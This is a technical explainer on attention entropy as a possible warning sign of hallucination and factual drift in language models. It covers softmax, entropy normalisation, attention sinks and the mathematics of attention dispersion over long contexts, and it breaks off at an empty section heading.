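# Attention entropy as a signal of hallucination and factual drift in language models

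## How a language model attends as it writes, and what counts as a hallucination

Attention entropy is a measure of how widely a language model spreads its attention over the earlier text each time it produces a new piece of text. The value is low when a few words take most of the attention and high when many words get a little each. Several researchers have proposed it as a warning sign of hallucination, meaning fluent output that is false or that the supplied text or image does not support. The attention-collapse hypothesis is a more specific claim about long outputs. It holds that attention flattens as an output grows, and that the flattening accompanies, or even causes, invented and false content. ("Collapse" means flattening here, though other writers use the word for attention that narrows to a few tokens.)

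### Writing one token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token is often three or four characters long (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*). Given a prompt, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A simple rule then picks either the most probable token (greedy decoding) or a random one, weighted by the probabilities (sampling). The model adds the chosen token to the end of the text and runs again on the longer text.

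Engineers call this loop autoregressive generation. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, for machine translation, and it already generated text this way. Each new token is added to the input for the next step. When a model produces the 400th token of its answer to a 100-token prompt, it can draw on 499 earlier tokens, 399 of which it wrote itself, including any mistakes. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) compares the result to a snowball, with one wrong token leading to more. The loop never revises a token once it is in the text, although the model may write a correction later.

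### One attention head

To predict well, the model has to combine information from different parts of the text. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the fragment "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". Here "it" could refer to the chicken (if the sentence continues "was too tired") or to the road ("was too wide"). The model represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Attention mixes information from the vectors for "chicken" and "road" into the vector for "it".

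A single attention head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It then scores every token so far, including the current one. To compute a token's score, the head takes the dot product of the current token's query and that token's key (the sum of the products of their matching entries) and divides it by the square root of the number of entries in the key. A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which sum to 1, by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Finally, the head multiplies each token's value vector by its weight and adds up the results.

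As an example with invented numbers, suppose the text so far is the four tokens "The Nile rises in", and "in" is the current token. The query for "in" is (1, 1, 2, 0). The keys have four entries, so the head divides each dot product by 2, the square root of 4.

| Token | Key | Dot product with query | Score | e to the score | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.07 | (0, 0) |
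| Nile | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.53 | (10, 0) |
| rises | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.20 | (0, 10) |
| in | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.20 | (0, 0) |

The weighted sum of the values is about (5.3, 2.0). More than half of the attention went to "Nile", so the output comes mostly from its value. A gap of 1 between two scores makes one weight about 2.7 times the other, so modest differences in score can produce quite concentrated attention.

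Now suppose that no key matches the query better than any other. The four scores are equal, so each token gets a weight of 0.25 and the output is (2.5, 2.5), an even blend. The result is the same whether the scores are all 0 or all 5, because softmax depends only on the differences between them. The weights always sum to 1, so a head cannot give every token zero weight, even when none is relevant. But the weights need not be even when the text holds nothing useful. Training could just as well produce a head that puts nearly all the weight on one fixed token.

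### Heads and layers

A word can relate to the text before it in several ways, but one head computes only one set of weights. Transformers therefore run many heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, and join their outputs. One head might follow grammatical agreement while another picks up names. These heads and some further processing make up a layer (or block), and the model stacks many layers, each working on the vectors from the layer below.

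Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per layer, but current models have far more. *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) gives the counts for several open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 32 heads (1,024 in total), Phi-4 has 40 layers of 40 (1,600), and Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 64 (4,096). A 200-token answer from Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of these, involves 204,800 separate sets of attention weights. To report a single attention entropy for that answer, researchers have to choose which heads and tokens to include and how to average them.

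Stacking layers also makes attention weights harder to interpret. By the middle layers, the vector at the position of "rises" already contains information from "Nile", so a head in those layers can attend to "rises" and still draw in information about the river.

### Factual errors, faithfulness errors and drift

The word "hallucination" covers several kinds of error, and attention bears more directly on some than on others. Huang and colleagues divide them into factual errors and faithfulness errors. A factual error is a false claim about the world, such as naming Thomas Edison as the inventor of the telephone, and checking it takes outside knowledge. A faithfulness error is output that the supplied text does not support, and a reader can detect it from that text alone. For example, a user might supply a passage that places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa,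 and the model's summary might place it in the "mountain ranges of central Africa". An output can contain either kind of error without the other. A summary that accurately repeats a document's mistake is factually false but still faithful, while adding a true detail that the document lacks makes a summary unfaithful without making it false.

Huang and colleagues also count ignored instructions and internal contradictions as failures of faithfulness, for example a solution that reaches 2x = 8 and then concludes x = 3. A more recent survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), uses the same two-way split. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) objects that the split confuses the origin of an error (a misused input or missing knowledge) with the standard for judging it (consistency or correctness). It prefers the older terms "intrinsic", for errors that contradict the input, and "extrinsic",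 for errors that come from gaps in knowledge. However, "extrinsic" has been defined in other ways. In earlier work on summarisation, an extrinsic hallucination was a statement that the source text neither supported nor contradicted. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts a newer usage, in which it is a statement that the model's training data does not support.

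The distinction matters here because the evidence is in a different place in each case. For the Nile summary, the right answer is in the text, so attention can land on the tokens that contain it or miss them. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) gives the intuition for such cases, which is that attention concentrates on the relevant tokens when the supplied knowledge supports the answer. For the telephone question, no earlier token contains the answer. Any knowledge the model has of the subject is in its learned parameters, and it is much less obvious how attention over the prompt should look when that knowledge is missing.

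Farquhar and colleagues distinguish "confabulations", answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, from other factual errors. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib may give the correct protein variant on one run and a wrong one on the next. A model that has learned a popular misconception instead gives the same wrong answer every time. If flat attention reflects a lack of knowledge, it might show up in confabulations, but there is little reason to expect it when a model repeats a falsehood it learned well.

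Factual drift is a rise in the share of false or unsupported claims as an output goes on. It is a property of the whole output, unlike a factual or faithfulness error, which is a property of a single claim. The idea comes from *Know When To Stop* (2024), which uses the term "semantic drift" and measures how cleanly a text separates into correct facts followed by incorrect ones. Suppose an answer makes ten claims and three are false. The answer has drifted if the false claims are the eighth, ninth and tenth, but not if they are the second, fifth and ninth.

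Measured hallucination rates therefore depend heavily on what researchers label. Jalilifard and colleagues count an entire response as hallucinated if even a minor part of it is fabricated. This rule is reasonable for a strict reader, but it makes long answers look worse even when there is no drift. If every claim has an independent 5% chance of being false, a one-claim answer has a 5% chance of being counted as hallucinated, and a twenty-claim answer has a 64% chance.

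### Scoring a detector

A hallucination detector is any procedure that gives each answer a score, with higher scores for more suspect answers. Researchers usually grade detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen hallucinated answer above a randomly chosen correct one.

Suppose a detector gives two hallucinated answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct answers scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The answer at 0.9 outranks all three correct answers, and the one at 0.4 outranks two of them. The detector therefore ranks five of the six possible pairs correctly, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. Perfect ranking gives 1.0 and guessing gives 0.5. A detector with a value well below 0.5 ranks answers backwards, but it is still informative because flipping the sign of its scores corrects the order. AUROC does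 not show what score should count as a hallucination, or how many false alarms a given threshold would raise.

Output entropy, a rival signal that comes up throughout this subject, is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token. It is low when one candidate takes nearly all the probability and high when many candidates are about equally likely. It describes uncertainty about the next token, whereas attention entropy describes how widely the attention weights are spread over the tokens already in the text. In *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models*, Adeseye, Adeseye and colleagues (2026) record the two separately at every token.

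### The attention-collapse hypothesis

Versions of the hypothesis have been around for some time. Huang and colleagues mention that attention may become diluted across positions as a sequence gets longer, and list this as a possible source of reasoning errors. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) proposes that models that describe images hallucinate objects because their attention becomes dispersed. As a description grows, the model has to keep attending to the relevant regions to stay consistent with earlier sentences, but also attend to new regions to avoid repetition. In *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, More and Pawar (2026) propose that the pattern of attention stays consistent through the layers when reasoning is sound, and shifts erratically and becomes highly dispersed when reasoning fails.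 *Shadows in the Attention* (2025) gives a causal version, in which added context gradually pulls the model's focus away, causing its internal representations to drift and leading to wrong answers.

These proposals differ in detail, but as a claim about long outputs that could support a warning signal, the hypothesis needs four premises:

1. Attention flattens as the text grows.
2. Errors become more frequent as the text grows.
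3. At a comparable point in the text, flatter attention goes with false content.
4. The link between attention and errors carries information that length and output entropy do not.

The first two premises could both be true and attention entropy could still be useless as a signal of hallucination. If attention flattens and errors increase as outputs get longer, the two will correlate across any collection of long outputs, even if they are otherwise unrelated. Token position alone would also predict the errors. Premise 3 includes the words "at a comparable point" to rule out this length confound. A fair comparison is between token 300 of a correct answer and token 300 of a false one.

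Premise 3 could also hold without the first two. Attention might be flatter in wrong answers than in right ones of the same short length, which would make attention entropy a useful signal but would not support the idea of a collapse over long outputs. Premise 4 concerns whether attention entropy is useful enough to justify measuring it, given that length is trivial to measure and output entropy takes very little computation. Output entropy also has to be adjusted for length. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) divides it by the number of tokens, because longer sequences otherwise accumulate more of it. The four premises do not include the claim that flat attention causes errors, which a warning signal does not need but a repair that works by sharpening attention would.

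A model with no relevant evidence to draw on might be expected to spread its attention evenly across tokens, as the single head does in the equal-scores example above. Van Dijk (2026) argues in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* that near-uniform attention is more likely where the model lacks reliable knowledge and no token stands out.

Attention entropy is also practical because the model produces the attention weights while writing a single answer. Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, requires sampling several answers to the same question, grouping them by meaning and measuring how much the meanings vary. They used ten generations per question, and More and Pawar put the usual requirement at five to ten. Output entropy takes just as little computation as attention entropy, but there are reasons to distrust it.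 Van Dijk points out that training rewards fluent continuations, so a false statement can receive high probability. More and Pawar add that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model according to people's ratings of its answers, often leaves it overconfident.

Hallucinations may also occur without flattened attention, however. The survey by Huang and colleagues that mentions dilution also describes models that prioritize nearby words and neglect the supplied context. These models attend to the wrong words, but their attention need not be spread more evenly. Van Dijk expects hallucinations to arise from misplaced confidence, with attention highly concentrated on misleading tokens. If van Dijk is right, the warning sign for confident errors is low attention entropy, contrary to premise 3.

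## What attention entropy measures

Attention entropy applies Claude Shannon's measure of spread to the attention weights of one head at one token. If the head has n tokens available and gives them weights p₁ to pₙ, its entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ), or −Σ p ln p for short.

Natural logarithms give the result in nats. Some papers use base 2 and report bits; 1 nat is about 1.44 bits. A weight of zero adds nothing to the sum. H is 0 when one token gets all the attention, and it reaches its maximum, ln n, when all n tokens get equal weight.

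In the four-token example "The Nile rises in", the weights were 0.07, 0.53, 0.20 and 0.20, which give an entropy of 1.16 nats, against a maximum of ln 4, or 1.39. Raising e to the power H gives the effective number of attended tokens, which is the number of equally weighted tokens that would have the same entropy. Here it is 3.2 out of 4, even though "Nile" alone takes more than half the attention. Small weights together add a lot of entropy, and a thousand-token text has many of them.

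### Raw and normalised entropy

The maximum, ln n, rises as the text grows, so a token late in an answer can have higher entropy than an early one simply because it has more tokens to attend to. Many researchers therefore divide H by ln n to get normalised attention entropy, which runs from 0 to 1 at any length. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this as its default, and *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) also divides by ln n.

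Normalising entropy by dividing it by ln n does not remove the effect of length. Suppose a head always gives 0.6 of its attention to the first token and spreads the other 0.4 evenly over the rest. Its entropy H is 0.673 + 0.4 ln(n − 1). As the context grows from 101 to 1,001 tokens, H rises from 2.52 to 3.44 nats, and the effective number of tokens rises from 12 to 31. Normalised entropy falls from 0.545 to 0.497, because ln n rises proportionally more than H, from 4.62 to 6.91. Raw and normalised entropy therefore change in opposite directions even though the head uses the same rule to distribute its attention at both lengths.

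Other adjustments have similar problems. Van Dijk measures how far the weights are from uniform with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which equals ln n − H. In the example it rises from 2.10 to 3.47, which would again suggest concentration. Li and colleagues also define an entropy over the first 256 positions only, with those weights rescaled to sum to 1. A fixed window like this keeps n constant but ignores attention to later tokens. With a window of 100 tokens, the example head's entropy would drop from 2.50 to 0.52 nats, because most of the evenly spread attention moves outside the window and the first token receives most of the remaining weight.

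If two tokens have the same number of earlier tokens available, n, raw entropy, normalised entropy and van Dijk's divergence all rank them in the same order by how flat their attention is. The rankings can differ only when n differs, as it does in any study of growing text.

The choice between raw and normalised entropy has affected findings. Li and colleagues studied mathematical reasoning by Qwen3-8B-Base, comparing the fifth of tokens with the lowest attention entropy in each response with the fifth that had the highest. The low-entropy tokens attended slightly further back in the text under normalised entropy, whereas the high-entropy tokens did so under raw entropy. Under every definition they tried, low-entropy tokens needed fewer positions to accumulate a given share of the attention. Counting those positions is a useful check on entropy because the count does not depend on a long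 tail of tiny weights in the same way.

### Attention sinks

Real heads behave much like the one in the example, which has a fixed preference for the first token. An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that takes a large share of attention whatever its content. The term comes from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), which measured how much attention the 4,096th token gives to the first, averaged over 256 texts. The share often exceeded half, except in the two bottom layers. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) reports that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to the start-of-sequence token on a typical prompt.

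How much attention a head gives the first token depends little on the meaning of the text. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted the heads that give the first token an average weight above 0.3 in 64-token sequences. In the base version of Llama 3 8B, 99% of heads did so on natural text, 91% on random tokens, and none on a single token repeated 64 times.

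*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets out a common explanation for sinks, which is that attention weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to puts its weight on a token that adds little to its output. Gu and colleagues found that the first token has a much smaller value vector than other tokens, so even a large weight on it has little effect. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that works this way. It attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start-of-sequence token. Its entropy is low in both cases, although it contributes almost nothing to the output in the second.

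An attention head can have low entropy even when the context contains nothing useful to it, though one might expect a model without relevant evidence to spread its attention evenly.

Sinks also mix two different things into one number. If a head gives the sink a share s, its entropy splits exactly into two parts:

H = [−s ln s − (1 − s) ln(1 − s)] + (1 − s) × H_rest

H_rest is the entropy of the attention over the other tokens, with their weights rescaled to sum to 1. In the 101-token example, raising the sink's share from 0.6 to 0.8 lowers H from 2.52 to 1.42 nats, although the rest of the attention is spread as evenly as before.

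A researcher interested only in the other tokens can therefore remove the sink's weight, rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1, and compute H_rest directly. In the example head, the remaining weights are equal, so H_rest is ln(n − 1), the maximum for n − 1 tokens. Its normalised value is 1 at both lengths, so by this measure the head's attention becomes neither flatter nor more concentrated.

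| Measure for the same head | 101 tokens | 1,001 tokens | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (nats) | 2.52 | 3.44 | Flatter |
| Effective number of tokens | 12.4 | 31.1 | Flatter |
| Normalised entropy | 0.545 | 0.497 | More concentrated |
| Divergence from uniform (nats) | 2.10 | 3.47 | More concentrated |
| Entropy within the first 100 tokens (nats) | 2.50 | 0.52 | Much more concentrated |
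| Entropy with the sink removed (nats) | 4.61 | 6.91 | Flatter |
| Normalised entropy with the sink removed | 1.00 | 1.00 | None |

The correction can be large. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (Mutisya and Mugane, 2026) reports that when a translation model processed four African languages, content words in the source sentence received only 9–17% of the attention, and most of the rest went to the end-of-sequence token. Removing language tags, punctuation and special tokens and rescaling the weights raised the similarity of the average attention to a uniform spread from 37% to 71%. The paper's entropy figures are harder to use because they range from 6.5 to 6.9 bits for sentences averaging 22.4 tokens, while even uniform attention over 22.4 tokens has an entropy of only about 4.5 bits.

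There are also reasons not to discard the sink. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) shows that if the sink's value vector is close to zero, the head's output equals the rescaled average over the other tokens multiplied by 1 − s, where s is the sink's share of attention. H_rest leaves out this factor, so a head that gives 99% of its attention to the sink can have a very high H_rest while contributing almost nothing to the model. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) makes a related objection to studies that exclude special tokens, since attention to those tokens may matter to the model. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent analysis arguing that the sink carries structured, global information that shapes what the model writes. Reporting s and H_rest separately would avoid most of these problems.

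Deleting the sink's weights after the model has run changes only the measurement, whereas deleting the token from the input changes the model's computation. Barbero and colleagues found that deleting the token made the attention patterns in Gemma 7B much smoother.

### Relevance and uncertainty

Entropy depends on the sizes of the attention weights, not on which tokens receive them. H is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, whether a head splits its attention equally between "Nile" and "rises" or between "The" and "in". A model summarising a long document could attend narrowly to the wrong paragraph and have the same entropy as one attending narrowly to the right paragraph. Entropy therefore would not distinguish hallucinations of the kind van Dijk expects, with attention concentrated on misleading tokens, from well-grounded answers.

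Some tokens need information from many places, so high attention entropy does not by itself indicate an error. It also differs from output entropy, which measures uncertainty about the next token. Li and colleagues compared the two over 97,995 tokens and found a weak negative correlation of −0.19. Words such as "Maybe" and "Wait" tended to combine an uncertain choice of token with concentrated attention, while "divide" and "minus" were often predictable but drew on widely spread attention. In one worked solution, the model wrote the nonsensical "x-2=e". Output entropy was high at the mistaken "e", but peaks in output entropy generally did not coincide with peaks in attention entropy. This was a single example, from a study of training rather than hallucination. The correlation does show that the two measures are far from interchangeable, so attention entropy could add information, but it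 does not show that attention entropy does so.

### From many entropies to one score

Researchers reduce the many entropies of an answer to a usable score in different ways, and the choices can change the result.

Some studies measure attention entropy only at the last token. *Integral Transformer* (2025) does so because the last token can attend to the most text, and *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* also uses the last token. A false name in the middle of an answer can affect this score only indirectly. Van Dijk instead averages over every generated token, which includes the false name but may hide its effect. If three tokens in a 200-token answer have entropies 2 nats higher than usual, the average rises by only 0.03 nats.

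*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* compared three layers and found that the first best separated correct from hallucinated answers on questions that came with a supporting passage. Sinks may be part of the reason, though the study did not test this. They are weak in the bottom layers, so entropy there mostly reflects attention to the text, while in higher layers it depends heavily on the sink's share. *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) instead sums entropy over layers, so a 64-layer model would score twice as high as a 32-layer model with the same average entropy per layer.

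**Heads.** A researcher can compute each head's entropy and average the results, or average the heads' weights and compute one entropy. If one head puts all its weight on "Nile" and another puts all its weight on "rises", each head's entropy is 0, so the mean is 0, but the averaged weights are 0.5 and 0.5, which have an entropy of 0.69 nats. With 32 heads each attending to a different single token, the mean would still be 0, but the entropy of the averaged weights would be 3.47 nats. The entropy of the averaged weights is never smaller than the mean of the head entropies, and the two are equal only when all the heads have identical weights. The gap measures how much the heads' weights differ. A rise in the entropy of the averaged weights could therefore mean that individual heads' weights have become more even, or just that the heads have begun attending to different tokens.

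*Should We Attend More or Less?* (2023) applies a second softmax to the averaged weights before computing the entropy. Because the weights already lie between 0 and 1, the second softmax makes them nearly equal. If one token out of 100 had all the attention, it would be left with 2.7%, and the entropy would be 4.60 nats instead of 0, just below the maximum of 4.61.

Averaging over heads can also hide a signal that only a few of them carry. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) found this for a different statistic, the attention weight each token gives to the previous token. In certain heads, this weight was higher in correct answers than in incorrect ones, but averaging across all heads largely obscured the difference. Keeping every head separate avoids the problem, but a detector then has a thousand or more inputs and needs enough labelled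 answers to learn which of them matter.

More and Pawar summarize an answer's attention entropy by its mean, its maximum, and a measure of how much it varies between layers. In their classifier for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, a high maximum predicted a wrong answer, while the mean received a weight of the opposite sign. The mean and maximum are likely to be correlated, and a classifier weighs each statistic with the others held fixed, so the opposite signs do not establish that wrong answers had lower average entropy. The maximum also tends to grow with the length of an answer, because it is taken over more tokens and because later tokens can have higher raw entropy.

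| Source | Tokens | Heads | Layers | Adjustment for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van Dijk | Mean over generated tokens | Separate | Separate | ln n − H |
| More and Pawar | Mean and maximum over the answer | Mean of head entropies | Combined across all layers | None |
| Li and colleagues | Each token | Entropy of averaged weights | One middle layer | H ÷ ln n |
| *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* | Each token | Separate | Separate | H ÷ ln n |
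| *Integral Transformer* | Last token | Mean of head entropies | Separate | None |

Two other variants sometimes appear under similar names. *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* also computes an "incoming" entropy, which measures how evenly a token receives attention from later tokens, so it isn't available when the model generates that token. In *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) study models that describe pictures and compute entropy over only the image patches.

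### Whether attention shows what a model uses

All these measures assume that attention weights are related to how the model reached its output. Researchers have argued about this since at least 2019, when Jain and Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation*. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested both ideas on text classification, question answering and natural language inference. They mainly used recurrent networks, an older design that reads text in order, with a single attention layer on top.

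Attention agreed only modestly with the other measures. On film reviews, its rank correlation with a gradient-based measure (how much the prediction changes when a word's input changes slightly) was 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Changing the attention weights often had little effect on the prediction. For one negative review, shuffling them at random changed the predicted probability by a median of only 0.006, and specially constructed weights that were quite different gave practically the same prediction. However, changing the weights did change the prediction for hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words are decisive.

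The shuffling test is relevant to attention entropy because shuffling the attention weights among words leaves their entropy unchanged. Where shuffling had little effect on the prediction, the prediction was insensitive to which words received the large weights, which entropy does not measure.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each text, detached from the network that had learned to produce them, which made alternatives easy to find. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention. They succeeded, but the resulting weights differed less from the originals. They then gave various sets of weights to a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. On the diabetes records, the original weights gave an F1 score (an accuracy measure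 from 0 to 1) of 0.75, compared with 0.50 for the alternative weights and 0.40 for uniform ones. The learned weights evidently contained information about which words mattered.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also replaced the original models' attention with uniform weights, which have the highest possible entropy. F1 barely changed for telling world news from business news (0.964 to 0.960) but fell moderately on the diabetes records (0.78 to 0.71). They concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what one wants from an explanation, since attention may offer a plausible account of the prediction without faithfully describing how the model arrived at it. Later, *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) looked for alternative weights in question answering and inference but could not produce different ones, so the original criticism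 may apply mainly to classification.

These experiments apply only partly to today's language models. In a transformer, information passes between tokens only through attention, so attention almost certainly matters, but the mixing of information across layers makes the weights harder to interpret.

Attention weights also don't reflect the size of the vectors they multiply. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) pointed out that a token's contribution to a head's output is its weight times its transformed value vector, and proposed measuring the length of that product. In BERT, an early transformer that analyses text, separator tokens received very large weights but contributed little. Across heads and texts, larger weights on these tokens tended to go with shorter transformed value vectors, with a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for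 ordinary words.

Accounting for vector length can change the entropy considerably. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.6 to a sink whose vector has length 0.1, and 0.4 to a content word whose vector has length 2. The entropy of the weights is 0.67 nats, close to that of an even split between two tokens. Multiplied by their weights, the vectors have lengths 0.06 and 0.8, so the content word accounts for about 93% of their combined length. The entropy of those shares is 0.25 nats.

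Attention entropy could still be a useful warning signal even if attention weights explain the model's reasoning poorly, because it might differ reliably between true and false output. To show that flat attention causes hallucination, researchers would have to change the attention weights inside a language model and find that this made its answers more or less accurate.

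## Whether attention flattens as the text grows

Premise 1 of the attention-collapse hypothesis is that attention flattens as the text grows. The mathematics of softmax gives good reason to expect this, and a few studies have measured it in trained models. The literature is confusing, though, because researchers use "collapse" for several different phenomena, some of which lower attention entropy.

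### Meanings of "collapse"

*Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses the word to mean flattening, where a head's attention approaches an even spread as the context grows. Premise 1 depends on this sense of the word.

*Variance Sensitivity Induces Attention Entropy Collapse and Instability in Transformers* (Hong and Lee, 2025) uses "attention entropy collapse" to mean the opposite, that attention concentrates on a single token and its entropy falls towards zero. This happens during training and makes training unstable. Hong and Lee trace it to softmax's sensitivity to the variance of the attention scores. For example, three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, an entropy of 0.83 nats. Tripling the scores to 6, 3 and 0 gives the first token 95% of the attention and cuts the entropy to 0.21 nats. Hong and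 Lee found that such concentration makes gradients (the signals used to adjust the model's parameters) explode, and that controlling the variance of the scores prevents the collapse. *SSA* (2025) also uses "attention collapse" for softmax attention concentrating on one token, but there the cause is an unusually large value in the input.

In rank collapse, the token vectors become more and more alike. Flat attention can cause this, because a head that attends evenly to all tokens gives each one the same average. Finally, some authors say that attention has collapsed when a model repeats the same words in a loop. The next token then becomes nearly certain, so output entropy falls, but attention entropy could rise or fall.

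### Why softmax flattens

Suppose a head's highest score for n tokens exceeds its lowest by at most D. Softmax exponentiates each score and divides each result by their sum. The largest exponential is at most e^D times the smallest, and the sum is at least n times the smallest, so no attention weight can exceed e^D / n. If D stays fixed while n grows, every weight shrinks towards zero.

The same bound applies to entropy. If no weight exceeds e^D / n, then −ln p is at least ln n − D for every token, so H is also at least ln n − D. Normalised entropy is therefore at least 1 − D / ln n, which approaches 1 as n grows, so attention eventually flattens by either measure.

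As an example, suppose that one relevant token scores 6 points above all the others, which are tied.

| Tokens available | Weight on the relevant token | Entropy (nats) | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.80 | 1.40 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 5.52 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.039 | 9.02 | 0.98 |
| 100,000 | 0.004 | 11.49 | 1.00 |

The head prefers the relevant token just as strongly in every row, but the irrelevant tokens outvote it by sheer number.

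Earlier researchers had noticed this dispersion in experiments, but Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues gave the first rigorous proof in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024). They also showed that a transformer with a finite vocabulary has bounded attention scores, so every head that attends to the whole text must eventually disperse its attention as the text grows. They then trained a model with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its accuracy fell from 98.6% on sets of 16 to 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384, as its attention spread out.

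However, attention may not flatten until the text is very long. Veličković and colleagues gave two Gemma models a code file of about 4,000 tokens and measured the range of each head's scores. The average range in Gemma 2B was 5.69, and a head with that range can give any single token a weight of at most 0.074 at that length. But the widest range in Gemma 2B was 14.78, and for that head the bound doesn't limit the weights until the text exceeds 2.6 million tokens. For a Gemma 7B head with a range of 32.74, the text would have to exceed 100 trillion tokens.

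The assumption that D stays fixed as the text grows is the easiest one for trained models to escape. The proof requires a fixed bound, but a head may operate far below it and use a wider range of scores on longer texts. The example head in the previous section, which always gave 0.6 of its attention to the first token, has to do this. Its score for the first token must exceed the others by 5.0 when there are 101 tokens and by 7.3 when there are 1,001. In general, a token keeps a constant share of attention only if its lead over the other scores grows as fast as ln n.

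A model can also avoid dispersion by limiting how many tokens receive weight. Some layers attend only to a window of recent tokens, so n stops growing once the text fills the window. Other designs replace softmax with a function that can give a token a weight of exactly zero. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that with one such function, entropy can stay at or below ln k however long the text becomes, where k is the number of tokens with nonzero weight.

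### Scaling scores with length

If a token's lead has to grow like ln n, a natural fix is to multiply all the scores by a factor proportional to ln n. Several models and context-extension methods already do this or something similar. Chen and colleagues list Qwen, SSMax and SWAN-GPT as scaling by ln n and YaRN as scaling by the square of ln n, and they try to explain why the logarithm is the right order of magnitude.

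In their simplified model, each token has a score of 1 for itself and a lower score, ρ, for every other token. The head multiplies these scores by γ ln n, where γ is a constant, before applying softmax. The token's own term becomes n^γ, and the other tokens' terms add up to about n^(1 + γρ). The two are equal at the threshold, γ = 1/(1 − ρ). If ρ is 0.5, the threshold is 2, and the weight a token gives itself is as follows.

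| γ | 100 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.092 | 0.0099 | 0.0010 |
| 2 (threshold) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

Below the threshold, attention becomes uniform as the text grows. Above it, each token attends only to itself and the layer stops mixing information. The change between the two becomes more abrupt as the text grows, so Chen and colleagues call it a phase transition. When some tokens are more similar to the attending token than others, there can also be a middle range of γ in which attention concentrates on a small group of the most similar tokens, which is presumably what a language model needs.

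The model also links flattening to rank collapse, in which all the tokens end up pointing in the same direction. Below the threshold, this happens after a single layer if the text is very long and the layer passes on only the output of attention. With ρ = 0.5, two tokens that start with a similarity of 0.5 end up with a similarity of 1 below the threshold, 0.8 at the threshold and 0.5 above it. Real transformers weaken this effect by adding each token's old vector to the new one. Gradients through the attention layer also vanish below the threshold, whereas they explode in the concentrated state that Hong and Lee studied.

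These results come from a very stylised setting. The token vectors serve as the queries, keys and values, they are roughly equally far apart, and the experiments use random vectors instead of text. If scores are instead independent random draws from a normal distribution, Chen and colleagues find that scaling by the square root of ln n is enough. This is probably because the highest of n random scores rises with n, so a longer text is more likely to contain a token that stands out. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) develops the theory further for a fixed query over a random context. Finding out which assumption best describes a given head requires measurements on real text.

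### Measurements in trained models

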